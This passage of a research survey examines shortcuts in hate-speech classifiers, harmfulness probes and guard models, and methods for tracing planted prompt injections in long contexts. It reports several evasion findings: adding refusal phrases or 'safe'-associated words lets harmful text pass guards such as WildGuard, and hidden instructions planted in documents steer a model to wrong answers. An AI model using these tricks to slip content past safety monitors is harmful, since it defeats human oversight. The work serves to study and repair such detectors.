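Deleting the identifiers more than halved the false alarms, but the classifier missed more hate speech. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms by as much and kept recall above its original level, but lowered F1 by about one point. The weaker penalty improved every measure, but its gain in F1 was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The benefits were smaller for classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Their accuracy on news articles was already 92.3%, and the stronger penalty raised it to 95.4%.

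The evidence that the penalty worked comes from the news articles. The lower attribution scores after training are not evidence of this, because training minimised those scores. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* that penalising BERT's attention to identity terms made attention much less useful for finding the bias that remained. Leave-one-out and gradients summarised by their L2 norm still worked.

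### HateCheck

The news articles test only harmless mentions. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 3,728 short test cases that also covers hateful mentions. The researchers chose its 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Many cases differ by only a word or two, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". The labels don't depend on any classifier, because five annotators labelled every case. Their agreement was near-perfect (a kappa of 0.93), and the researchers dropped cases on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

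A BERT model trained on tweets correctly labeled only 21% of neutral statements about protected groups and 22% of positive ones as non-hateful. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Jigsaw, did so for 84% of the neutral statements and 54% of the positive ones. SiftNinja, also commercial, labeled all of them correctly but caught only 9% of the hateful cases in the test suite. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one test shows only that a classifier lacks that weakness.

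### A word that is needed and a word that is enough

Suppose that a text contains an identity term, a, and an expression of hatred, b. It is hateful only if it contains both, so h = a·b. A poor classifier flags any text that contains either, so d = max(a, b). With both present, the Shapley value of a is ½ for either target, as in the earlier examples. For two features, the Shapley formula reduces to

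φₐ = ½ × [v({a}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({a, b}) − v({b})]

The first bracket measures whether a is enough by itself, and the second measures whether a is needed when b is present. The brackets are 0 and 1 for h, and 1 and 0 for d. Both pairs average to 1/2, so the two attributions match on a hateful text even though the classifier also flags every harmless mention of the group.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore give each word two scores. Let a be the word at position i, a′ a replacement, y the classifier's prediction and y′ the opposite prediction. For texts c similar to the original,

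necessity = P(f(c with a′ at i) = y′, given that c has a at i and f(c) = y)

sufficiency = P(f(c with a at i) = y, given that c has a′ at i and f(c) = y′)

A word's necessity is the chance that replacing it reverses the classifier's prediction. Its sufficiency is the chance that inserting it into a text with the opposite prediction changes that prediction to the original one.

To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues replace the word, often together with some of its neighbours, and count how often the prediction changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others, and compare the predictions with a baseline. They generate about 100 altered texts of each kind for each word. The necessity estimate gives more weight to texts in which few words changed, and the sufficiency estimate gives more weight to texts in which few original words remained. Both estimates simplify the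 definitions, because the researchers don't check the prediction for every text c before making the replacement.

The replacements come from a version of GPT-2 that Balkır and colleagues trained on 130,430 harmless texts. A model trained on all kinds of comments might write something hateful around the word "Muslims". The classifier would then correctly flag the result, but the flag would be wrongly attributed to the word "Muslims" instead of the hateful text around it.

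They trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three datasets: Founta and Davidson, which contain tweets, and Vidgen, which contains Reddit posts. In each pair, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general, which doesn't need to target a protected group. They computed the scores on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims, then measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive statements about the same groups. The table shows the results for the word "Muslims".

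| Classifier | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers have nearly the same SHAP score, but one flags harmless statements more than three times as often as the other. Their sufficiency scores do differ, and across all six classifiers and both groups, sufficiency has a correlation of 0.95 with the share of harmless statements flagged, compared with 0.76 for SHAP. SHAP is therefore informative too, and twelve data points are too few for a precise comparison. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" a score of about zero for the Davidson hate classifier,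 which flagged 78% of the harmless statements.

A classifier with low necessity scores may make a different error, which is to flag hostile sentences whether or not they target a protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, and it flagged 37% of sentences that insulted objects, such as cauliflower. It also flagged 72% of sentences that attacked individuals, but that is hardly a mistake for a classifier of general abuse.

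A word's high sufficiency for the prediction is a fault only if the word is not sufficient for the true label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) applies similar definitions to the label and calls a feature spurious if its sufficiency is low. By this standard, an identity term is spurious even when a sentence would not be hateful without it. The paper includes the caveat that a strict reading would make every word spurious, because context can alter the effect of any word.

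### From words to concepts

A classifier can also treat a whole theme as sufficient to label text as hate speech. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) studied descriptions of protected groups that use words of disgust or anger. Such descriptions are common in hate speech, but they also occur when someone objects to it, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting".

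They took 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful HateCheck cases of this kind and measured a classifier's accuracy at every possible threshold. Falsely learned sufficiency is

1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold

A classifier that gives insults and objections to them the same scores is right half of the time at any threshold, so it gets 0.5. Of three public classifiers based on RoBERTa, TweetEval got 0.50, Civil Comments 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40, so TweetEval barely distinguished the two kinds of text.

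The second measure needs no labelled test cases. It adapts TCAV, the method that helped informed participants in the dog-breed study. The user supplies examples of the concept, and a linear model finds the direction that separates their activations from those of random texts. TCAV usually reports how often a small step in this direction raises the classifier's score. Nejadgholi and colleagues also measure the size of the increase, because a concept can raise the score slightly on every text without overriding the context. For the TweetEval classifier, the average increase was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For the other two classifiers, it was at most 0.05.

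The two measures agree less on finer concepts. For anger towards groups that are not protected, Civil Comments and TweetEval have nearly the same false sufficiency, 0.35 and 0.36, but their TCAV increases differ, at 0.02 and 0.17. The anger test uses only ten sentence templates, so it is hard to know which measure is wrong. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their scores only for comparing classifiers, and the user has to name the concept first.

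### Newer models

Most of these results come from classifiers that are small and old by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's models. However, trigger words cause related errors in some current probes. Wang and colleagues extended the tests to language models with three to eight billion parameters. They replaced each identity term with terms for other groups, recorded how much the prediction changed, and checked whether attribution gave high scores to the terms that affected the prediction. For race, the best correlation was 0.66 with BERT and 0.32 with Qwen3-4B. The methods that best revealed the bias were different from those that did best on deletion tests.

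Attribution was also unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models. Swapping identity terms in a validation set worked better and usually took fewer resources. This method ranked the language models by bias perfectly.

Current models still make such errors, but fewer of them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four recent language models reached a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97% on HateCheck, but changing only the identity term still reversed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two somewhat older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, raised the original kind of false alarm when they flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

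### Why attribution worked here

Researchers suspected identity terms before Kennedy and colleagues computed their attributions, since Dixon and colleagues had already described the bias. Anyone who saw "muslim" near the top of a list of hateful words could also recognise the problem. Even an incomplete list of terms could be enough to work with. Wang and colleagues could detect and reduce gender bias using only a few pronouns, although they measured the bias with 222 words for each gender.

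Kennedy and colleagues' 20 words with the highest SOC scores also included "nitrous" and "niro", which have nothing to do with hate. This may be because BERT splits rare words into fragments, and both words begin with the same two letters as a common slur. The scores could also be noise from a few posts. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss these words, and their tests would not show whether the classifier relied on them.

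People could also label hate without consulting the classifier, so Kennedy and colleagues could tell when the classifier was justified in using an identity term. They were also able to confirm, on news articles and held-out posts, that the penalty had improved the predictions as well as the explanations. Templates made such checks easy, since one sentence with a known label can be reused as a test case for every group. Prompts to a generator have no such fixed labels, because their harm depends on the generator's answer.

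## Shortcuts in guard models and probes for language models

Developers usually train guard models and probes on prompts already labelled as harmful or harmless, and use the label as a proxy for the harm of the generator's answer. The harmful prompts often come from different collections than the harmless ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets of labelled prompts, most of which contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising a collection's layout or typical phrasing instead of harm.

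### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate one dataset of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts, using the activations in a model's last layer at the last token of each prompt. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

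The probes did much worse on new datasets. For this test, they were trained on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two sets of harmful prompts. They accepted 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset, Dolly. But they caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and one probe caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

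For six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A badly placed threshold could cause low detection rates, but it can't explain this result alone, because a probe that consistently scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones would flag at least as large a share of them at any threshold.

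Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. Their accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to tell the datasets apart, though this doesn't prove that the probes use it.

To find out, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure and length. A question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. A probe that recognised harm would stop flagging these prompts, but accuracy fell by about 60 to 90 percentage points, to between 8% and 37%, across three models and four datasets. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets without changing their meaning, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

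The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged.

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.5% | not tested |
| Harmless | 79.4% | 4.0% |

With the original phrasing, removing the harmful content lowered the share of prompts flagged by only 20 points. With harmless content, changing the phrasing lowered it by 75 points. This comparison applies leave-one-out to whole aspects of a prompt instead of single words, and it shows that phrasing could trigger the probe almost by itself. The missing figure, the share of harmful prompts flagged in the new phrasing, would show whether harmful content can do so too. If the probe flagged these prompts, it would resemble the hate speech classifier that flags any text containing either of two features. If it did not flag them, phrasing would explain nearly all of the probe's behavior.

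The rewrites are imperfect controls. Wang and colleagues asked for replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, which can produce odd sentences. A paraphrase also changes many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the phrasing matters.

Single words also affected the probes. XSTest, a set of test prompts, includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

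Reading a different layer, using a different type of classifier or starting from a base model (one without instruction tuning) made little difference. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect that understanding. But they ran this check on four of the original datasets, where wording is a good guide to whether a prompt is harmful, and did not include the harmless rewrites.

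They also conclude that superficial patterns are inherent to probing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides some evidence that the training data are part of the cause. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, which contrasts its 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. He measured the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On types of prompt absent from training, probes on four base models reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

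The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models refuse needlessly, with a set of toxic prompts for comparison. The probes' AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier's was 0.64. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A probe can therefore learn more than keywords if keywords don't predict harm in its training data, but it may still react to how harmful a prompt sounds. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors.

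### Keywords in guard models

Guard models learn from similar data, and one can search that data for shortcuts without running the model. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, scored each word w by its local mutual information with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y given w) / p(y)]

In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, the words most closely tied to the "safe" label reflected the grammatical form of a prompt more than its topic. A word scored high for a label if it was common and occurred much more often under that label than under the other.

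Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether guards react to such words. They made meaningless strings of words associated with the "harmful" label, which a guard should accept. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these strings as they got longer. To test whether guards also miss harmful prompts, the researchers added words associated with the "safe" label to 683 of them, with random words as a control. NemoGuard's misses rose from about 40 to 135. WildGuard's rose from about 5 to 20, a small increase equal to about 2% of the prompts.

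Results on ordinary benchmarks are also evidence against a simple keyword explanation. Words associated with "safe" make up about 10% of the words in a harmful prompt in WildGuard's training data. They make up 36% in XSTest's harmful prompts, more than in its harmless ones, yet WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to subtract the influence of keywords from the guard's output f:

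f_corrected(x) = f(x) − α × λ × f(x with its words shuffled)

Shuffling destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, so the guard's score for the shuffled text estimates how much the words contribute by themselves. The weight λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with a label, and α sets the strength of the correction. These words caused errors but also helped the guard reach correct verdicts. At full strength, correcting for words associated with "harmful" raised WildGuard's average precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with "safe" raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

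We can also test which parts of a prompt affect a guard's score by revealing the prompt from left to right and recording the score at each step. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the scores of several guard models often jump when a single suspicious fragment appears. These score changes are attributions for one fixed order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. A jump alone doesn't show that the guard is using a shortcut, because the fragment may be what makes the prompt harmful.

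Word statistics can miss shortcuts too. In online comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the ten words most strongly associated with the label were all insults. None referred to the eight identity groups marked in the data, while UNMASK's proposed patterns covered six of the groups.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts. The malicious ones include harmful requests, attempts to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC over all the predictions was 0.912. Across four models, the AUC was between 8.0 and 16.5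 points lower on held-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation.

Part of the gap may come from combining the scores of different probes. A separately trained probe scores each held-out dataset, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Combining scores on such different scales can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts in its held-out dataset well. But AUCs within single datasets, which avoid this problem, ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so some probes ranked unfamiliar prompts badly.

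To find out which features were responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features that people can try to interpret. A linear probe on these features computes

score = Σ zⱼ × wⱼ + b

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, wⱼ its coefficient and b a constant. The attribution of feature j is its term in the sum, zⱼ × wⱼ. It can look odd. For one malicious prompt written in plain English, a feature interpreted as non-English or encoded text contributed 10.79. The feature for chemicals and explosives, which were the prompt's subject, contributed only 3.16.

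Fomin's remedy is to retrain the probe without each dataset i in turn and see whether a feature keeps its coefficient. The retention score is

rⱼ = minimum over i of [wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ]

with values limited to between 0 and 2. A score near 1 means that the coefficient hardly falls whichever dataset is missing. A score near 0 means that it depends on a particular dataset. The corrected attribution is zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ.

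Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features (28%) with the largest coefficients on Llama were shortcuts, as were 44% of those on a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

#### A numerical example

Suppose a probe learns from three datasets and a prompt activates three features. The numbers are invented, but they are similar in size to those in Fomin's example.

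| Feature | z | w | w without dataset 1, 2, 3 | r | z × w | z × w × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemicals | 1 | 3.0 | 2.9, 3.1, 2.7 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| Layout typical of dataset 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8, 0.36, 1.9 | 0.20 | 10.8 | 2.16 |
| Phrased as a command | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 3.80 |

The layout has the highest ordinary attribution, but its coefficient falls from 1.8 to 0.36 when dataset 2 is left out of training, so the correction moves it to last place, below the chemicals. This is the intended result, but the command now ranks first. If the malicious prompts in all three datasets are phrased as commands, its coefficient stays high whichever dataset is left out, although commands are often harmless. Retention shows whether a feature's weight depends on one dataset, not whether the feature is related to harm. The phrasing that misled the probes of Wang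 and colleagues could be a shortcut that datasets share in this way. Fomin acknowledges a related limit, that the test understates the gap when datasets are built with the same methods.

Retention can also make a genuine feature look like a shortcut. One dataset, Mosscap, supplies nearly all of the benchmark's attempts to extract a secret password, and it accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would lose its weight if the probe were trained without Mosscap, because few other prompts contain them. All the Mosscap prompts also share the same system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads first), so retention can't distinguish a feature that detects the attack from one that detects these instructions.

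The correction also makes the scores less faithful to the probe. In the example, the layout really did contribute 10.8 of the 17.8 points, and a developer who wants to know why the probe flagged the prompt needs that figure. For finding detector-only features, the amount that the correction removes may be more useful:

zⱼ × wⱼ × (1 − rⱼ)

This gives 0.3 for the chemicals, 8.64 for the layout and 0.2 for the command. The high value for the layout makes it suspect, but the shared shortcut still goes undetected.

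#### Stability and causation

The correction changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention (r) of 0.265, and those that replaced them had 0.990. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because multiplying by r is bound to push down features with a low r. There is better evidence that retention measures something useful, since features above the cut-off carried more information about the label on average (0.048 compared with 0.020) and fired at more similar rates across datasets.

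Removing all 14 shortcuts from the probe's input changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin thinks other features compensated for the missing ones and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment shows why these shortcuts are hard to remove. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the dataset and deleted them before training the probe. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21 points on one and falling by 34 on another. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

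### A refusal that makes harmful text look safe

Guard models that classify responses allow a cleaner experiment because the harmful text already exists. An experimenter can add an irrelevant phrase without having the generator answer again, and the text stays just as harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to test whether guards treat refusal language as a sign of safety.

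Their suspicion came from counting labels in the guards' training data. WildGuardMix, the training data of WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training data of another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts are labeled "harmful". Developers often collect safe responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't, so responses rarely contain both a refusal and harmful content.

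Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar pattern in the safety part of RewardBench2, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The odds ratio between apologetic refusals and the label was 161. They did not test a model on these data, so their result shows only that the data contain a shortcut that a model could learn.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. They added refusal phrases to harmful responses and left the prompt and the harmful text unchanged. A guard fails on a harmful response if it flags the original but passes the response with at least one of three refusal phrases added. As a control, they repeated the test with three neutral sentences. The table shows failures as a percentage of all harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. The last column refers to a repair, described below, that they tried on seven of the guards.

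| Guard | Refusal phrases | Neutral sentences | Refusal phrases, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72 | 0.71 | 2.85 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71 | 4.98 | 11.70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96 | 5.67 | 8.51 |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 18.09 | 4.61 | 0.35 |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 6.38 | 4.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87 | 4.96 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03 | 3.90 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57 | 5.28 | – |
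| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93 | 3.55 | – |

The neutral sentences are a control, since any added text can change a few verdicts. For WildGuard, refusal phrases caused more than 50 times as many failures as neutral sentences. For the two Nemotron guards, the difference was at most 1.4 points, so the refusal wording probably did not cause most of their failures.

WildGuard's failures also depended on the meaning of the phrase. A fragment that did not express refusal caused no failures, and the failure rate rose step by step as Feng and colleagues completed the phrase, from 4.63% to 21.35% in one series. The guard therefore responds to something like how strongly a phrase expresses refusal, which a word list would capture poorly.

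The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train had three of the four highest failure rates. The Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, to which its developers had added 5,200 safe responses of more varied kinds, such as explanations of the harm or offers of other help. This is consistent with the imbalance causing the shortcut. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and the developers of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard have not disclosed their training data. Retraining one guard on balanced data would be a more direct test.

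Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal. These guards often labeled harmful text as safe for reasons other than mislabeling the response as a refusal. When a phrase changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard.

### Masking the components behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards by switching off some of their attention heads and neurons. To choose the components, they gave each one a gate m, either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and trained the gates while leaving the guard's weights unchanged. The training objective was to minimise

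L = λ₁ × L_correct(m) + λ₂ × L_shortcut(1 − m) + γ × L_size

The first term rewards the retained components for reproducing the guard's normal verdicts. The second rewards the removed components, run without the retained ones, for reproducing the mistaken verdicts. The third keeps the number of removed components small. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples in which a refusal phrase had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary responses. They then permanently deleted the removed components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

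The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. On two other test sets, it fell from 20.35% to 4.14% and from 17.00% to 4.00%. The repair also mostly worked when the refusal phrase appeared in a different part of the response than in training, which suggests that the same components contribute to the shortcut wherever the phrase occurs. The two GuardReasoner models improved least.

On unaltered responses, the average F1 hardly changed (75.3% before and 75.0% after). But average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so some guards had begun to flag more responses in general, including harmless ones. For LlamaGuard3 1B, the reported F1 and recall imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. Lowering its threshold would also have prevented some of the failures, with a similar rise in false alarms. WildGuard's improvement is harder to explain by more frequent flagging, because its failures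 fell by 35 points while its precision fell only from about 87% to 81%.

Removing only attention heads left WildGuard's failure rate at 16%. Removing only neurons cut it to zero but lowered F1 on unaltered responses from 76% to 42%. Removing both reduced the failure rate to 2.85% and kept F1 at 76%.

The repaired guards could still recognise real refusals. For the five guards that label refusals, F1 on that label changed by at most 2.1 points, while the share of harmful responses misclassified as refusals because of a refusal phrase fell from 25% to 8% on average. The shortcut and the recognition of refusals therefore depend on partly different components.

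### Finding a suspect and testing it

Attribution to words did not uncover any of these shortcuts. Wang and colleagues became suspicious because probes failed on new datasets, Tasawong and colleagues used word statistics, and Feng and colleagues counted labels. Controlled edits then showed that the classifiers relied on the suspected features. Fomin did use attribution to find suspect features but did not edit any prompts to test them, and it is still unknown whether each of the 14 features misleads the probe on real prompts. One could test the layout in the numerical example by reformatting the prompt without changing the request and measuring how far the probe's score falls.

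The search for components in Feng and colleagues' repair is a form of attribution, applied to parts of the guard instead of parts of the text. The search could succeed because controlled edits had already supplied hundreds of examples of the fault. Deleting the components then directly tested whether they mattered.

A broad edit such as a paraphrase doesn't identify which words made a probe flag a text, but attribution could help find them. In the harmless rewrites by Wang and colleagues, any word that pushes a probe towards flagging the text is a candidate shortcut. A developer could use attribution to rank the words in the rewrites that a probe still flags, then change the top few one at a time to see whether the probe's output changes.

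Feng and colleagues' responses could also test attribution methods on a fault that nobody planted. WildGuard passed about 100 harmful responses because of an added refusal phrase. A faithful method that attributes WildGuard's harm score to the words in these responses should give the phrase a large negative score. If a neutral sentence replaces the phrase, that sentence should score close to zero.

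The refusal phrase is a detector-only feature because adding it did not change the harmful text. The evidence is weaker for the words Tasawong and colleagues added to harmful prompts, because they did not check whether those words also changed a generator's answers.

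## Tracing a harmful output back to the text that produced it

To explain why a generator wrote something harmful, a developer has to trace the output back to the words that caused it. Tracing is easiest to test when researchers have planted the cause themselves, as they did with shortcuts in classifiers. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid passages in long documents that led a language model to a wrong answer, then tried to trace the answer back to those passages. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated most of these experiments with a faster method.

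In some tests, the researchers inserted an instruction to give the wrong answer at five random places in documents that averaged 10,600 to 18,400 words, and split each document into 100-word passages. In others, they planted false facts in five of the 50 passages that a search system retrieved to help answer a question. The model that generated the answers was usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each tracing method named five passages, and the researchers measured its precision and recall against the planted ones.

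The researchers chose the wrong answer in advance, so they could recognise a successful attack by searching the output for that answer, without a judge. The experiments therefore test tracing separately from the measurement of harm.

### Searching by halves

TracLLM attributes the probability of the wrong answer to passages in the input, with the answer's wording held fixed. Suppose a document has 200 passages. TracLLM halves it repeatedly until there are more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 25. It scores each group as a unit, keeps the best five, splits them in half and scores the ten halves. After six rounds of scoring, five single passages remain. The search needs at most 58 group scores. Shapley values stay practical to compute because each round compares at most ten groups.

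TracLLM scores each passage or group with three methods and uses the highest score. The first method is leave-one-out. The second, single-text contribution, measures how probable the answer is when the passage or group is the only context. The third is a modified Shapley value, which samples 20 orderings and averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions. Wang and colleagues explain this change with two passages, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie." The answer that Alice is taller than Charlie needs both, so whichever passage is added second gets all the credit, and an ordinary average over the orderings would halve that credit.

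For the earlier functions h = a·b and h = max(a, a′), this modification gives both features a score of about 1, so it finds causes that work only together as well as causes that can replace each other. But the scores no longer add up to the output, and they leave out the orderings in which a feature reduces harm. When h = a + ½c − ac, c gets a score of ½ even though removing it from the full prompt makes the output more harmful.

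Wang and colleagues also prove that the search always finds the responsible passages if the answer appears only when all of them are present, or if it appears whenever at least one is. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact, not estimated from a sample, and that the user asks for at least as many passages as are responsible. It does not cover mixtures of the two cases, such as two different pairs of passages that each produce the answer.

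### Following the model's attention

When a language model writes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. A single run of the model gives every input token a score, which is its average weight over all heads and all tokens of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that attention concentrates on a few tokens in each passage, often punctuation marks, so averaging over the whole passage dilutes its score. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage.

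The other problem is that passages calling for the same answer compete for attention. If m tokens look identical to an attention head, each can receive at most 1/m of its attention. AttnTrace draws 40% of the passages at random, computes the scores, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. With five planted passages, each one drawn competes with about 1.6 others on average instead of four.

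Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address a different weakness, which is that some heads are more informative than others. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to s while the model writes the answer. To learn the weights θₕ, they delete random pieces of text from training examples and record how the probability of the answer changes. AT2 thus predicts the results of deletion tests, and once trained it needs no deletions for a new answer.

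The table compares the methods on instructions planted in MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and on false facts planted in HotpotQA, a similar set. ContextCite is a version of LIME that scores passages. In self-citation, the model names the passages it relied on.

| Method | Instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False facts: precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
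| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
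| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on planted instructions is close to the maximum possible here. Some instructions ran across two passages, so each document had about six planted passages, and a method that returns only five can't find them all.

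Leave-one-out does badly because any one of the five planted passages can produce the wrong answer by itself. Single-text contribution tests whether a passage is enough on its own, and here it almost matches TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation. But when two planted passages produce the wrong answer only together, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, single-text contribution found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the false facts, compared with 95% and 91% for TracLLM. In a similar experiment, AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on instructions and slightly better on false facts. A harmful prompt that needs both a content feature and a compliance feature resembles the two-passage case.

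### Text that caused the answer and text that resembles it

A planted passage usually contains the wrong answer or something close to it, so a method could find the passage by matching words, without any information about the generator. Wang and colleagues tested this in the TracLLM experiments by ranking passages by how close they were in meaning to the answer. This baseline reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61 on MuSiQue, about as good as ContextCite. Like the edge detector in the tests of saliency maps, it doesn't use the model being explained, so its results show that much of the success in finding planted passages doesn't require access to the generator.

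AttnTrace also works on models whose attention weights are secret. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the questions, then used Llama-3.1-8B's attention to trace the answers. With three planted instructions, recall was 0.92, almost the same as for Llama's own answers (0.93). These attributions can't be strictly faithful to GPT-5, because they describe how another model processes the same text. They succeed because both models connect the passage with the answer. A compliance feature might be harder to trace this way, since it need not resemble the answer and may not affect the second model.

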